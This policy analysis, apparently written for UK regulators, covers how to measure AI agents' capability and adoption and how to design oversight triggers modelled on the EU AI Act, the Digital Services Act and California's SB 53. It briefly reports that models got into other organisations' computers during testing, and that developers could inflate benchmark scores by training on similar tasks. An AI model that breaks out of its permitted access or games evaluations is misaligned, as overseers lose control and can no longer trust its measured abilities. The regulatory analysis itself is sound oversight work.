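This is awkward for a consumer regulator, because booking a train, returning a jumper or changing energy supplier takes most people between 2 and 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian studied software tasks, so their finding may not apply to errands, but a regulator shouldn't assume that a five-minute errand will be easier for an agent than a 20-minute one. The time a task takes people can be a poor guide to its difficulty for agents in other fields too. Nguyen and Fithian mention that METR found only a weak relationship for video-understanding tasks, and that Mertens and colleagues (2026) found the same across a broad range of economically useful work.

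Other measures of capability have similar problems. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing scale has equal units, as a thermometer does. Strictly, then, nobody can say whether AI improved more this year than last. Regulators can often manage without that comparison, but they need to know whether agents can do a particular job that they couldn't do before, and how often they get it wrong.

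The time horizon is still useful for comparing models. When Nguyen and Fithian estimated each model's ability from its successes and failures, without converting it into human time, the results were almost identical to METR's after rescaling. METR's chart may therefore be a good measure of general skill at software tasks, even if the hours and minutes can't be taken quite literally.

Developers could also distort the measure. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks were between one and four hours long, the range that mattered most for the best models of 2025. The tasks' topics were public, so a developer could have raised its model's score by training it on similar problems, perhaps without intending to. A regulator therefore has good reason to keep some of its own test tasks secret.

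### Tests closer to paid work

Software can check the answers to most of METR's tasks, which is unusual in paid work. Mazeika and colleagues introduced the *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025 to test agents on real freelance projects. The score is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent initially scored 2.5%. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2.

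On these figures, the best score rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months, which weakens the argument that agents are only good at well-defined problems. The index can still measure further improvement, though at this pace it may not for long. Freelance projects differ from consumer errands, however, because a client can inspect the finished work and reject it, while a consumer may discover a mistaken purchase only after the agent has paid.

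A shopping app may also run on a cheaper, weaker model than the one with the best score. A regulator should therefore test the best models to see what is coming, and also test the products people use to find current problems.

A benchmark for a regulated field would be more relevant still. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) tests models in 11 fields, including finance and law. The best model scored only 12% overall, so the benchmark can still measure large improvements. But Kan and colleagues chose fields where they expect AI to earn the most money, and deliberately left out insurance, which the FCA regulates. An overall score also doesn't show how well agents do in finance alone. An agent that is poor at professional financial work might still be able to make everyday payments, such as a gas bill, and might also send money to the wrong person.

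A regulator could commission a narrower test for payments. Agents would use dummy cards to buy goods from imitation shops, some of which would have hidden fees, misleading countdown clocks or fake reviews. Testers would record whether each agent bought the right item, stayed within its budget and refused to pay an obvious fraudster. For the ICO, they could also record whether the agent gave the shop personal data that the purchase didn't require. Software could mark most of this, so the regulator could repeat the test every month.

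### Reliability

If an agent makes ten purchases a month and gets 99% of them right, a customer has a 70% chance of at least one mistake within a year. At 99.9%, the chance is 11%. These figures assume that mistakes are spread evenly, which doesn't seem to be true of agents.

Nguyen and Fithian looked at a model's repeated attempts at the same tasks. The model got the same result every time on 83% of tasks, compared with the roughly 60% they would have expected if each attempt had been independent. In a similar example from METR, which used tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

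Agents that buy things may fail repeatedly in the same situations. Most customers would then have no trouble, while a few would have the same problem every month, perhaps because they live in a flat with an unusual address or need a screen reader. An average error rate would hide this, so a regulator should also publish results for different groups of customers and types of purchase.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), a reanalysis of tens of thousands of METR's runs, finds that a horizon curve alone cannot show whether an agent becomes more or less likely to fail as it works through a task. Repeated attempts can show this, under certain assumptions. If failures come mostly at the start, a quick check by the user might catch them, but if they build up over time, a limit on task length would help more.

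Proving that an agent is very reliable takes a lot of testing. The complaints team in the earlier example could cope only if no more than 0.1% of purchases went wrong. To be 95% confident that an agent meets that standard, testers would need about 3,000 purchases without a mistake. For 0.01%, they would need about 30,000. The purchases have to be different, because buying the same item repeatedly would show little about how the agent handles other purchases. METR's usual evaluation has roughly 1,000 runs, which is too few for either standard.

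A regulator could reduce the work of testing by concentrating on mistakes that are expensive or hard to undo. Paying a fraudster matters more than choosing the wrong colour of towel, and a test that counts the two equally could rank a dangerous agent above an annoying one. Giving some of the same shopping tasks to ordinary customers would also help, because people make mistakes too and the agents' results could be compared with theirs.

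### Autonomy

An agent's success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how much help it had. Suppose two agents each complete 90 of 100 purchases correctly, but one asks its user five questions and the other asks 60. The first is more autonomous, but it isn't necessarily better. If 20 of the purchases involved an unexpected fee, the first agent should probably have asked about all 20.

Testers could count how often an agent asks for help, how often a person has to step in, and how often the agent goes ahead when it should have asked. The last count is the most useful for a regulator because it measures mistakes that the user has no chance to prevent. It also requires someone to decide beforehand when an agent should ask, which regulators have not yet done for most purchases.

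METR measures its time horizon on agents working alone, so the measure doesn't show how much a person could improve the result. A rule requiring users to make a short check could be worthwhile if that check catches most errors. But if users approve everything without reading it, the agent is effectively acting alone, whatever its seller says about human oversight. Users will probably look more careful in a laboratory test with paid participants than they are at home.

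### From tests to everyday use

Agents tend to do worse at real work than on benchmarks. In its original study, METR found that they were less successful at messier tasks. In later work, METR found that agents performed substantially worse when it judged the quality of the whole result instead of relying on automatic checks. Code can pass every automatic test and still be too untidy to use.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) compares agents with the company's own research work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents completed without human help 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. How reliable they looked depended on the task. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, which involve watching a model as it learns, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks related to running finished models.

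Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap between tests and practice is enormous. He compares an estimate of the best models' 80% horizon on 1 September with data from inside OpenAI. The estimate is 26.7 hours, which is 133 times the figure of about 12 minutes from OpenAI's data. The ratio falls to 33 when Naam compares the same models, and it is 41 for Google's models.

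These ratios are less certain than they look. The 26.7-hour figure is an extrapolation from a combined index of benchmark scores, not a measurement by METR. Critics have told Naam that the index may be unsuitable and that some of the real tasks may have been impossible. Employees may also give agents the jobs they most want to avoid. But even if the true ratio were five, a regulator that took benchmark results at face value would seriously overestimate what agents can do in everyday use.

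A regulator who looks only at today's products could make the opposite mistake. Companies can close part of the gap without waiting for a new model, by giving an agent better tools or access to a customer's past orders. Benchmarks are therefore more useful as an early warning, while data from real use is more useful as evidence of current harm.

### Who runs the tests

Developers hold much of the best evidence about real use, and even independent testers depend on them. Anthropic gave METR (2026) ten working days of access to evaluate Claude Opus 5.5 before its release. METR used five tasks and was not paid. It drafted the summary, but Anthropic could review and edit it before METR approved the final version.

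METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic removed it, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR was free to disclose the removal and publish its main conclusions, but readers can't check how it reached them. A regulator that can legally demand information, such as the EU's AI Office, could see the full evidence even if it had to keep some of it secret.

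Outside testers are also fairly slow. METR needs at least one or two weeks to measure each model's time horizon, and sometimes longer if the model isn't public. It doesn't promise to test every important model, and in May it listed Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 among the recent models it had no time horizon for. This is reasonable for a small non-profit with its own research to do, but a regulator that needs results for every widely used agent will have to pay for the testing.

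UK regulators could build on Inspect, a free software framework for running AI tests developed by the government's AI Security Institute. METR switched to it in January 2026. When METR ran its original tasks on both its old system and Inspect, o3's time horizon fell from 94 minutes to 78, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. Both changes were within the margin of error, but they are large enough to mislead anyone tracking a trend. A regulator should record the exact version of the agent, the software and the tasks for each test, and rerun an older agent whenever it changes the test.

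## Measuring how widely agents are used

A capability test can show that an agent buys the right train ticket 99 times out of 100, but not how many people have given an agent their card details. A regulator needs adoption data to find that out, and most of the available data covers AI in general rather than agents specifically.

### Four questions in one

Surveys often merge four different things:

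- using any AI, such as a chatbot or a program that sorts invoices
- using agents
- relying on agents in regular work, so that the work would suffer if they stopped
- letting agents act without a person's approval.

Estimates of how widely agents are used can depend heavily on how much autonomy an agent must have to be counted. In October 2026, the Bank of England and the FCA published the fourth edition of their joint survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 80% of the 105 firms that completed the full survey had deployed agents, but only 2% had deployed agents with broad autonomy, which the survey defined as agents that start and carry out actions with limited human involvement at the time. A news report that used only one of these figures could greatly overstate or understate the use of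 agents in British finance.

The 2% represents about two firms, but the share of firms whose agents do something without approval is probably well above that. Some 46% of firms had agents that could carry out actions within preset rules, and 22% had agents that needed approval for certain actions, which suggests that those agents could take others alone. Nobody can calculate the share from these categories, but a regulator could ask firms directly whether any of their agents complete actions that affect customers before a person has approved them.

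These figures also don't measure how much firms rely on agents. The Bank of England itself has 2,000 agents across 5,800 employees and expects to have 5,000, according to Technology Record's *Agentic AI marks new operational phase for financial services*. In a count of organisations, it would add one to the total, the same as a small broker with one agent. Marketing can also distort the count. In one of its scenarios, the ICO expects companies to sell other technology as "agentic", and their customers might then report having agents when they don't.

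### Official business surveys

The US Census Bureau publishes figures on businesses' AI use every two weeks. It divides a sample of about 1.2 million businesses into six panels and contacts each panel every 12 weeks. The Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts AI use at between 17% and 20% of businesses from December 2025 to early May 2026. TechInformed reports just over 21% for the second quarter. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that only about 10% of businesses responded when the Bureau added more detailed AI questions that winter. That still produced about 117,000 responses, but the results could be biased if businesses that use AI are more or less likely to reply than others.

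Rewording the Bureau's survey question greatly increased the reported rate of AI use. Until late 2025 the Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services", and fewer than 10% said yes. In November it began asking about use in any business function, and the figure rose to 17.3%, according to EIG, a US research group. In manufacturing, the reported rate rose by 159%. A regulator with a 15% adoption threshold would have seen it crossed because the question changed.

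Surveys also give different answers depending on whether they count firms or people. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, compares three US surveys from the end of 2025:

| What the survey counted | Share |
|---|---|
| Firms that use AI | 18% |
| Workers who use generative AI for their job | 41% |
| Workers who used it every day in the previous week | 12% |
| Workers employed by a firm that uses AI | 78% |

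Much of the gap comes from firm size. Companies with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of US firms but employ 56% of workers, and they are the most likely to use AI. The choice of respondents also matters, because the 78% comes from senior executives, who may feel pressure to say that their firm uses AI. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries and found that 69% of firms used AI, but that the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

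A yearly survey coordinated by Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found in 2025 that 20% of EU enterprises used AI, ranging from 5.2% in Romania to 42% in Denmark, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025). The uses listed in The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies* include analysing text and making images, but not agents. A yearly survey can also miss a lot of growth. Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026) reports that AI use in Finland rose by 17 percentage points in a year, to 55% of enterprises in spring 2026, but it came out only in late November.

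In the UK, the Office for National Statistics (ONS) found that 35% of businesses with ten or more employees were using AI in June 2026, up from 12% in late 2023. Only 10% of those businesses said they used it extensively, which is about 3.5% of all businesses of that size. The ONS list of technologies includes language models, image tools and robotics, but does not list agents separately.

Comparing the ONS's December and June figures could overstate recent growth in AI use. In late December 2025, 25% of UK businesses used AI, according to ONS's *Business insights and impact on the UK economy* (2026). The June figure is ten points higher, but it leaves out the smallest businesses, of which 28% used AI, while the December figure covers businesses of all sizes. In its July bulletin, the ONS also advises caution because it often adds, removes or changes questions.

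Another UK government survey is closer to what a regulator needs. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026) covers how often businesses use AI and how much human oversight they keep. Interviewers spoke to 3,503 businesses by telephone between January and April, and the results came out in October. Six months is reasonable for careful research, but agents can change a lot in that time.

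### Surveys that ask about agents

The Bank of England and FCA survey is the most useful official source on agents, although it has come out only every two years since 2022. If agents' share of some activity passed 2% just after one edition and doubled every six months, it would reach 32% by the next. The regulators also warn against comparing editions directly. The share of firms using AI was 58% in 2022, 75% in 2024 and 86% in 2026, but different firms answered each time.

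The survey covers only the agents that financial firms use, so it leaves out their customers' agents. No more than 9% of firms expected to use agents for sensitive activities, such as starting payments, within the next year. A bank with no such plans could still process millions of payments made by shopping agents that its customers got from a technology company.

Consultancies' surveys cover more industries. In McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), 40% of respondents from organisations with revenues above $1 billion said they were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. "Scaling" could mean a few hundred staff using a coding agent or a whole claims department running on agents, so these figures are better for following a trend than for measuring how much organisations depend on agents.

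### What developers can see

Developers could answer many of these questions from their own records, because most agents send their requests to a model that the developer runs. The measures they choose to publish can be much less informative. Young (2026) reports in *Adoption Telemetry* that Microsoft counts someone as an active user of its Copilot assistant after one intentional action in 28 days. Microsoft also has a stricter category, habitual users, for people who have used Copilot in at least nine of the past 12 weeks.

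Measured use can vary greatly depending on how strictly "use" is defined. ActivTrak, which sells software for monitoring staff, followed more than 120,000 workers and found that 82% of those who used AI were still using it the next quarter. Only about 2% had made it a consistent part of their work. ActivTrak set its own threshold for consistent use, and the figures cover AI tools in general, but a regulator should expect a similar gap for agents.

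Two other especially useful measures would be how long agents work between instructions and how often a person approves, corrects or stops them. Comparable data on delegated tasks and human override "are not yet available globally", according to *The Agentic Economy* (Gondauri and Batiashvili, 2026). OpenAI's figures on how often agents finished its research tasks without help come from its own expert staff, so they are a poor guide to how shoppers behave.

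Both measures are easy to misread. An agent may run for longer because its user trusts it with a bigger job, or because a website is slow. If users go from correcting 20 purchases in 100 to correcting 5, the agent may have improved, or they may have stopped checking. Refund requests can help show which explanation is right. They should fall if the agent has improved, so if they stay the same or rise, users are probably paying less attention.

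Outsiders can also track agent use through public software downloads. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites an analysis of 177,436 tools that developers created for agents between November 2024 and February 2026. Tools that change something, such as a file or an account, rose from 27% to 65% of usage, while the rest mostly help agents find or analyse information. This suggests that people are delegating more actions to agents, at least in software development. Software development accounted for 90% of one main type of download, so the data provide little evidence about the use of agents for shopping.

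### Payments and web traffic

Spending records do not rely on people's memories. Ramp, which provides company cards, found that 46.6% of businesses were paying for AI, more than twice the Census Bureau's figure. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* attributes the difference to the Bureau's old question, but the new question closed only part of the gap. Ramp's customers may also be more willing to adopt new software than most businesses. Its records omit free tools, which the ONS found were among the most common ways for retailers, hotels and manufacturers to use AI. They can also include subscriptions that nobody uses.

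For consumer protection, agents' purchases matter more than business spending on agents. Suppose agents make 0.25% of online card payments, the level at which the regulator in the earlier example had to decide on spending limits. A survey of 2,000 payments would include about five made by agents, and chance alone could put the estimate between 0.08% and 0.58%. A payment company with a million labelled payments would find about 2,500 agent payments and could place the share between 0.24% and 0.26%.

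Labelling the payments is the difficult part, because if an agent uses a card saved in its user's browser, the bank may see an ordinary purchase. Agent providers would have to attach a marker to each payment, and shops and payment companies would have to pass it on. Until most of them do, the labelled share of payments is only a minimum estimate of the share made by agents.

Shops can also count visits from software that identifies itself as an agent. Visits are a poor measure of purchases, because an agent that compares 12 shops and buys from one makes at least 12 visits. Visit counts could still be an early sign of uptake, since people may let agents search for products before they let them pay. No UK regulator appears to publish regular figures on agents' payments or visits.

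### Complaints and incidents

Complaints reveal harm that surveys of firms rarely ask about, but the total is hard to interpret. If complaints about agents rise from 100 to 400 a month while purchases rise from 100,000 to a million, the complaint rate falls from 0.1% to 0.04%, but four times as many people need help. A regulator needs the total to plan staffing and the rate to judge whether agents are getting safer.

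Many customers won't know that an agent was involved, especially if it belonged to the company they are complaining about. Complaint forms should therefore include a question about this, and the company should have to confirm the answer. No UK regulator appears to publish a count of complaints involving agents, so the first year of figures would mainly provide a baseline.

Incident reports are more detailed but less complete. Press coverage favours dramatic cases, and companies may not report the others even when the law requires it, as with OpenAI's RubyGems incident in May. A new reporting duty can also make incidents appear to increase when only the reporting has improved. Surveys of victims don't measure how common incidents are among all companies. IBM's 2025 study, which Canale and Soulis cite, found that one in five breached organisations had suffered a breach involving AI that staff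 used without approval, which doesn't mean that one in five of all companies has.

### Unsanctioned use at work

Surveys of firms can miss staff who use AI without their employer's approval, because the managers who answer the surveys can't report use that staff hide from them. Canale and Soulis cite a 2025 study of 48,000 people around the world in which 44% of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies, and 61% had avoided revealing their use.

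Comparing employers' answers with employees' gives a rough idea of the gap. ONS found that 55% of employed people used AI for work or education, compared with 35% of businesses. Some of that difference arises because the first figure includes use for education and because large firms employ more people. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* provides a closer comparison because the same businesses answered both questions. About 18% used AI in a business function, while 23% had workers who used it for their tasks. But these figures include only the use that employers knew about. Allen doubts that hidden use explains much of the difference between US surveys, since executives already report very high adoption.

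Agents are harder to find than chatbots. An employer can see staff visiting a chatbot's website, but an agent may be a few dozen lines of code on a laptop, and its encrypted connection looks like any other. Ordinary programs also connect to outside services and run commands, so this behaviour alone doesn't identify an agent. Canale and Soulis built a detector that looks for both this behaviour and connections to known AI services. In a small test with 12 artificial agents on one computer, it found every agent in most runs, but only about one scan in three detected an agent that ran intermittently.

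The ICO expects some staff to use agents without approval in both of its low-adoption scenarios. When agents are weak, some staff see the benefits but not the risks, and when agents are capable, staff have more reason to use them quietly. A regulator could therefore conclude that adoption is low partly because staff are hiding their use of agents. Anonymous employee surveys would help, particularly if they included a question about whether agents have access to customer records.

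### Why averages mislead

A low national average can hide heavy use in particular industries and among large firms. ONS found that 58% of information and communication businesses used AI, compared with 13% in construction. In Latvia, 62.9% of large enterprises used AI in 2026 but only 15.3% of small ones, according to the Central Statistical Bureau of Latvia's *Uzņēmumos pieaug mākslīgā intelekta izmantošana* (2026). Indeed Hiring Lab found that almost 6% of firms had advertised a job mentioning AI by the end of 2025, compared with half of the 1% of firms with the most job adverts.

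Suppose a market has 100 insurers and the three largest have 60% of the customers. If only those three use agents to settle claims, 3% of firms have adopted agents, but the agents affect 60% of customers. A regulator looking at the share of firms might decide to wait, although a single fault could already affect most of the market.

Firms can also depend on the same suppliers without knowing it. In the 2026 Bank of England and FCA survey, the three largest providers accounted for 79% of reported cloud and computing relationships. According to Lewis Silkin (2024), the closest comparable figure for 2024 was 73%, and the top three model providers had 44% that year. These shares are based on the number of relationships, so a supplier that runs one minor system for a bank counts as much as one that runs all its payments.

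### Four indicators for a regulator

A regulator of consumer agents could start with four indicators:

| Indicator | What to measure | Who could report it | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of firms | Firms whose agents dealt with customers in the past month, and their share of all customers | Regulated firms; the ONS could survey other industries | Every quarter |
| Share of transactions | Agents' share of online payments, by number and value | Banks, card networks and payment companies | Every month |
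| Authority delegated | Share of agents' actions completed without prior approval, by number and value | Companies that provide agents to the public | Every quarter |
| Dependence on a few providers | Share of agents' activity that runs on each company's models and computers | Agent providers, with checks against model and cloud companies' records | Every six months |

The first indicator needs a strict definition, so that a firm doesn't count as an adopter just because one employee tried an agent once. The second also needs a breakdown by type of purchase. Agents could make 1% of all payments but 20% of flight bookings, and the regulator would then want to deal with flights first.

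Delegated authority is the least developed of the four indicators. The FCA's Mills Review called in June for regulators to monitor the shift towards greater autonomy, according to Banking Dive, and this indicator would give them something specific to monitor. It should include the value of purchases, because people may approve large ones and leave small ones to the agent. If an agent makes 900 purchases of £20 alone and 100 purchases of £500 with approval, it acts alone in 90% of purchases, but those purchases make up only 26% of the spending. Providers should also report the most an agent can spend without asking, since an average wouldn't reveal a few users who have set no limit.

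For dependence, the combined share of the three largest providers is easy to understand but can hide a dominant one. Economists often use the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the companies' percentage shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squared percentage market shares, can differ widely between markets where the top three firms have the same combined share. Suppose the top three have 79% of the market and seven others have 3% each. The index is 2,224 if the top three have 30%, 30% and 19%, and 5,410 if they have 73%, 3% and 3%. The regulator should calculate the index separately for agents, models and cloud providers, because ten competing shopping agents may all run on one model.

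Some of this reporting would need new legal powers. The FCA can already ask the firms it regulates for data, but a company that supplies only the model may be outside its powers. In finance, the critical third parties regime could let regulators get data from the largest model and cloud companies once the Treasury designates them. For agents in other markets, Parliament might have to create a reporting duty.

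Companies will probably object to the cost and to revealing commercial secrets. The regulator could exempt small providers, collect totals instead of individual customers' records, and publish figures only for the whole market. It should start collecting data before agents are common, while payment labels and approval logs are still cheap to add.

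## Designing triggers that tie oversight to measurements

A regulator can decide in advance which measurements of agents' capability and adoption should lead to which actions. Otherwise, it could measure both every month and still do nothing with the results. Lawmakers in Europe and California and some AI developers have already written thresholds of this kind for AI, so there is some evidence of how they work.

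### The parts of a complete trigger

A trigger needs a threshold, a decision-maker, a response and a deadline. To work for years, it also needs a dependable source of data and a rule for ending the response once the problem has passed.

Suppose the ICO worries that shopping agents give shops more personal data than a purchase requires. A complete trigger might look like this:

| Part | Example | What goes wrong without it |
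|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Share of test purchases in which an agent gives a shop unnecessary personal data | Officials argue from anecdotes about whether agents are getting worse |
| Threshold | 5% in two monthly tests in a row | The number rises, but no result is ever high enough to require action |
| Data source | The ICO's own tests in imitation shops | The figure comes late, or only from the company that sells the agent |
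| Decision-maker | The ICO's head of technology | Each team assumes that another will deal with it |
| Response | Order the provider to fix the agent and report its progress | Officials start designing a response after the harm has begun |
| Deadline | 30 days after the second result | The matter stays "under review" |
| Standing down | Below 2% for six months | The order outlasts the problem, or officials drop it after one good month |

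The threshold requires two bad months because one could easily be due to chance. If an agent's true rate is 4% and the ICO makes 200 test purchases a month, the measured rate will reach 5% in any given month about 28% of the time, but in both of two given months only about 8% of the time. The stand-down level is lower than the threshold because, if both were 5%, an agent that hovered around that level would go in and out of supervision every few months.

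Governments often leave out parts of a trigger. The US order of June 2026 named a decision-maker, but officials restricted Fable 5 before they had set a threshold. The swine flu campaign of 1976 had no rule for when to stop.

### Thresholds already in force

The main thresholds for AI measure quite different things:

| Threshold | What it measures | What follows | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
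| EU AI Act: 10²⁵ calculations | Computing power used to train a model | Duties to assess and reduce risks, report incidents and secure the model | The European Commission |
| EU AI Act: 10,000 business users | A model's reach among EU companies | Nothing automatic, but it counts towards a decision to impose the same duties | The European Commission |
| EU Digital Services Act: 45 million users | Average monthly users in the EU | Risk assessments, audits and access to data | The European Commission, in line with population |
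| California's SB 53: 10²⁶ calculations, plus $500 million for the heavier duties | Computing power, then yearly revenue | Incident reports and, above the revenue threshold, a published safety framework | The state legislature |
| Companies' own frameworks | What a model can do in tests | Stronger safeguards or a delay | The company |

### Training compute in the AI Act

The European Commission's *Article 51* gives the AI Act's text as of 27 July 2026, after that month's amendments. A general-purpose model has systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", and the Act presumes that it does if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or ten trillion trillion basic calculations. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 52*, from a website that the Future of Life Institute runs, sets out what happens next:

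1. The developer notifies the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will.
2. It can argue in the notification that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk.
3. The Commission accepts or rejects the argument.
4. If the Commission rejects it, the model keeps its systemic-risk status and the extra duties apply.

The Commission can also designate a model that never crossed the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent experts. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. This is close to a complete trigger, although Article 52 sets a deadline only for the developer, not for the Commission.

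Computing power has two advantages as an indicator. Developers know roughly how much they will use before they start training, so the Commission can learn about a powerful model before it exists, and measuring computing power is much cheaper than testing what a model can do. But the link between computing power and capability keeps changing. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, points out that many recent gains came from work done after the main training run and from letting models compute for longer when they answer. A threshold based on training alone misses the gains from longer computation.

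The threshold is also becoming outdated. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass it within months. The code of practice for these models assumed that only about five to 15 companies would have the extra duties, while artificialintelligenceact.eu cites estimates of hundreds of models above the threshold within a few years. Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power behind leading models is growing four- to fivefold a year. At the lower rate, a model that matches the largest in the world today would have a sixteenth of the computing power of the largest in two years. The Act is aimed at the most advanced models, so the threshold will increasingly produce what are false alarms by the Act's own definition, and the AI Office has few staff to deal with them.

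The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, which the European Parliament and national governments can block but don't have to vote for. Article 51 obliges it to do so when necessary to reflect the state of the art. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported in July 2025 that the Commission would brief governments on its plans that September. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local firms. Governments whose companies are approaching a threshold have an obvious reason to call it outdated, but in this case independent experts, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, also supported a revision.

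In May 2026 the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* still described the threshold as "currently under review", and the July text kept it unchanged. The Act sets no date for this review, whereas the Commission has to check every year whether the list of high-risk uses needs changing.

### Business users in the AI Act

The AI Act also has a threshold for adoption. When the Commission decides whether to designate a model below the computing threshold, it must consider seven criteria listed in an annex, which is reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu. One is whether the model's reach gives it a high impact on the EU market, which the Act presumes once the model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Another is the number of registered end users, for which the annex gives no figure.

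A threshold of 10,000 businesses is low. If a payroll company with 12,000 small clients added an agent to its software, the model behind the agent might meet the presumption within a day, even if few clients used it. The threshold does little harm while it is only one of seven considerations, but it would be a poor automatic trigger.

According to CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*, researchers at the Commission's Joint Research Centre have proposed giving adoption more weight by making the number of people who use a model a key indicator. They also offer a way to measure and report that number. This would be closer to what a consumer regulator needs, provided the count includes people who use a model unknowingly through another company's agent.

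### ChatGPT and the 45 million users

The EU's Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms and search engines, puts its strictest duties on services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Companies must publish their user numbers every six months. Once the Commission designates a service, the company has four months to comply. Unlike many other laws, the Act also requires the Commission to adjust the threshold if the EU's population changes by 5% or more, and to end a designation if the service stays below the threshold for a whole year.

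ChatGPT has given this threshold its hardest test so far:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI reports 41.3 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search feature in the EU |
| October 2025 | OpenAI reports 120.4 million |
| First quarter of 2026 | The Commission's target for a decision passes |
| April 2026 | A German newspaper expects a decision within days |
| 31 August 2026 | The Commission designates ChatGPT, which now has 159.1 million search users |
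| End of December 2026 | OpenAI has to comply |

The Commission therefore took about ten months to act on a figure that was already 2.7 times the threshold, and the duties begin about 14 months after OpenAI reported that figure. Because reports are due only every six months, ChatGPT went from just under the threshold to far above it between one report and the next.

The delay was over whether a chatbot is a search engine, because the law defines a search engine as a service that lets people search "in principle, all websites". Nobody disputed the user figures. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) called the numerical case "unambiguous" and argued that the Commission should look at what people use the service for, even though it writes answers instead of listing links. The Commission eventually described ChatGPT as a "hybrid service", according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT,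 Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*.

Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, rightly see the decision as confirmation that the law can cover services that didn't exist when lawmakers wrote it. But they had set out the argument for designating ChatGPT three years earlier, so the Commission could have settled the definition before the number of users mattered. A regulator of agents should decide early which products its triggers cover. An agent that only pays bills and cancels subscriptions might be neither a platform nor a search engine, in which case these duties wouldn't apply to it, however many users it had.

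### Computing power and revenue in California

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold. These developers must publish a report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

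The revenue threshold protects small companies from costs they can't afford, but revenue is a weak indicator of how dangerous their models are. The threshold also takes effect with a delay. A start-up whose revenue jumped from $100 million to $2 billion during 2026 would have only the lighter duties until January 2027, however many people used its agents in the meantime.

Only the legislature can change SB 53's thresholds, which makes them harder to loosen quietly but slower to update. To partly offset this delay, the law requires the state's technology department to recommend changes every year from January 2027, though the legislature can ignore the recommendations.

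### The thresholds that AI companies set for themselves

Several AI companies promise stronger safeguards when a model reaches certain capabilities. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, later set one threshold at the point where a model could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a biological or chemical weapon. In May 2025 the company couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached this threshold, so it turned on the stronger safeguards. This is a good way to deal with an uncertain measurement, because testers don't have to prove that a model is dangerous before anyone acts.

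However, about a week earlier Anthropic had narrowed the security standard that went with those safeguards, so that it no longer required protection against the most sophisticated insiders. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the whole policy and dropped its promise to pause training if it couldn't show in advance that its safeguards were adequate, partly because competitors had made no such promise. Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has also let the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

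There may have been good reasons for each of these changes, but a company has the strongest reason to move its threshold when the threshold would constrain it, and nobody outside the company can stop it from doing so. Xavier, drawing on the International AI Safety Report, adds that the frameworks differ in scope and enforceability, and that there is still little evidence of how well they work.

SB 53 makes these promises somewhat firmer. Large developers can still loosen their frameworks, but they must publish any important change within 30 days, with their reasons. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for models with high hacking ability. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only if a model could also act autonomously for long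 periods. A regulator can avoid some such disputes by testing the wording on a few hypothetical models before adopting it.

### Matching the trigger to the harm

Severe misuse calls for a capability trigger, because one user may be enough to cause it. Loss of control can happen before a model has any customers, as when OpenAI's and Anthropic's models got into other organisations' computers during testing. A trigger based on adoption would not have activated in either case. The trigger has to work before release, so a regulator could choose which models to examine based on computing power, then use tests to decide what to do about them.

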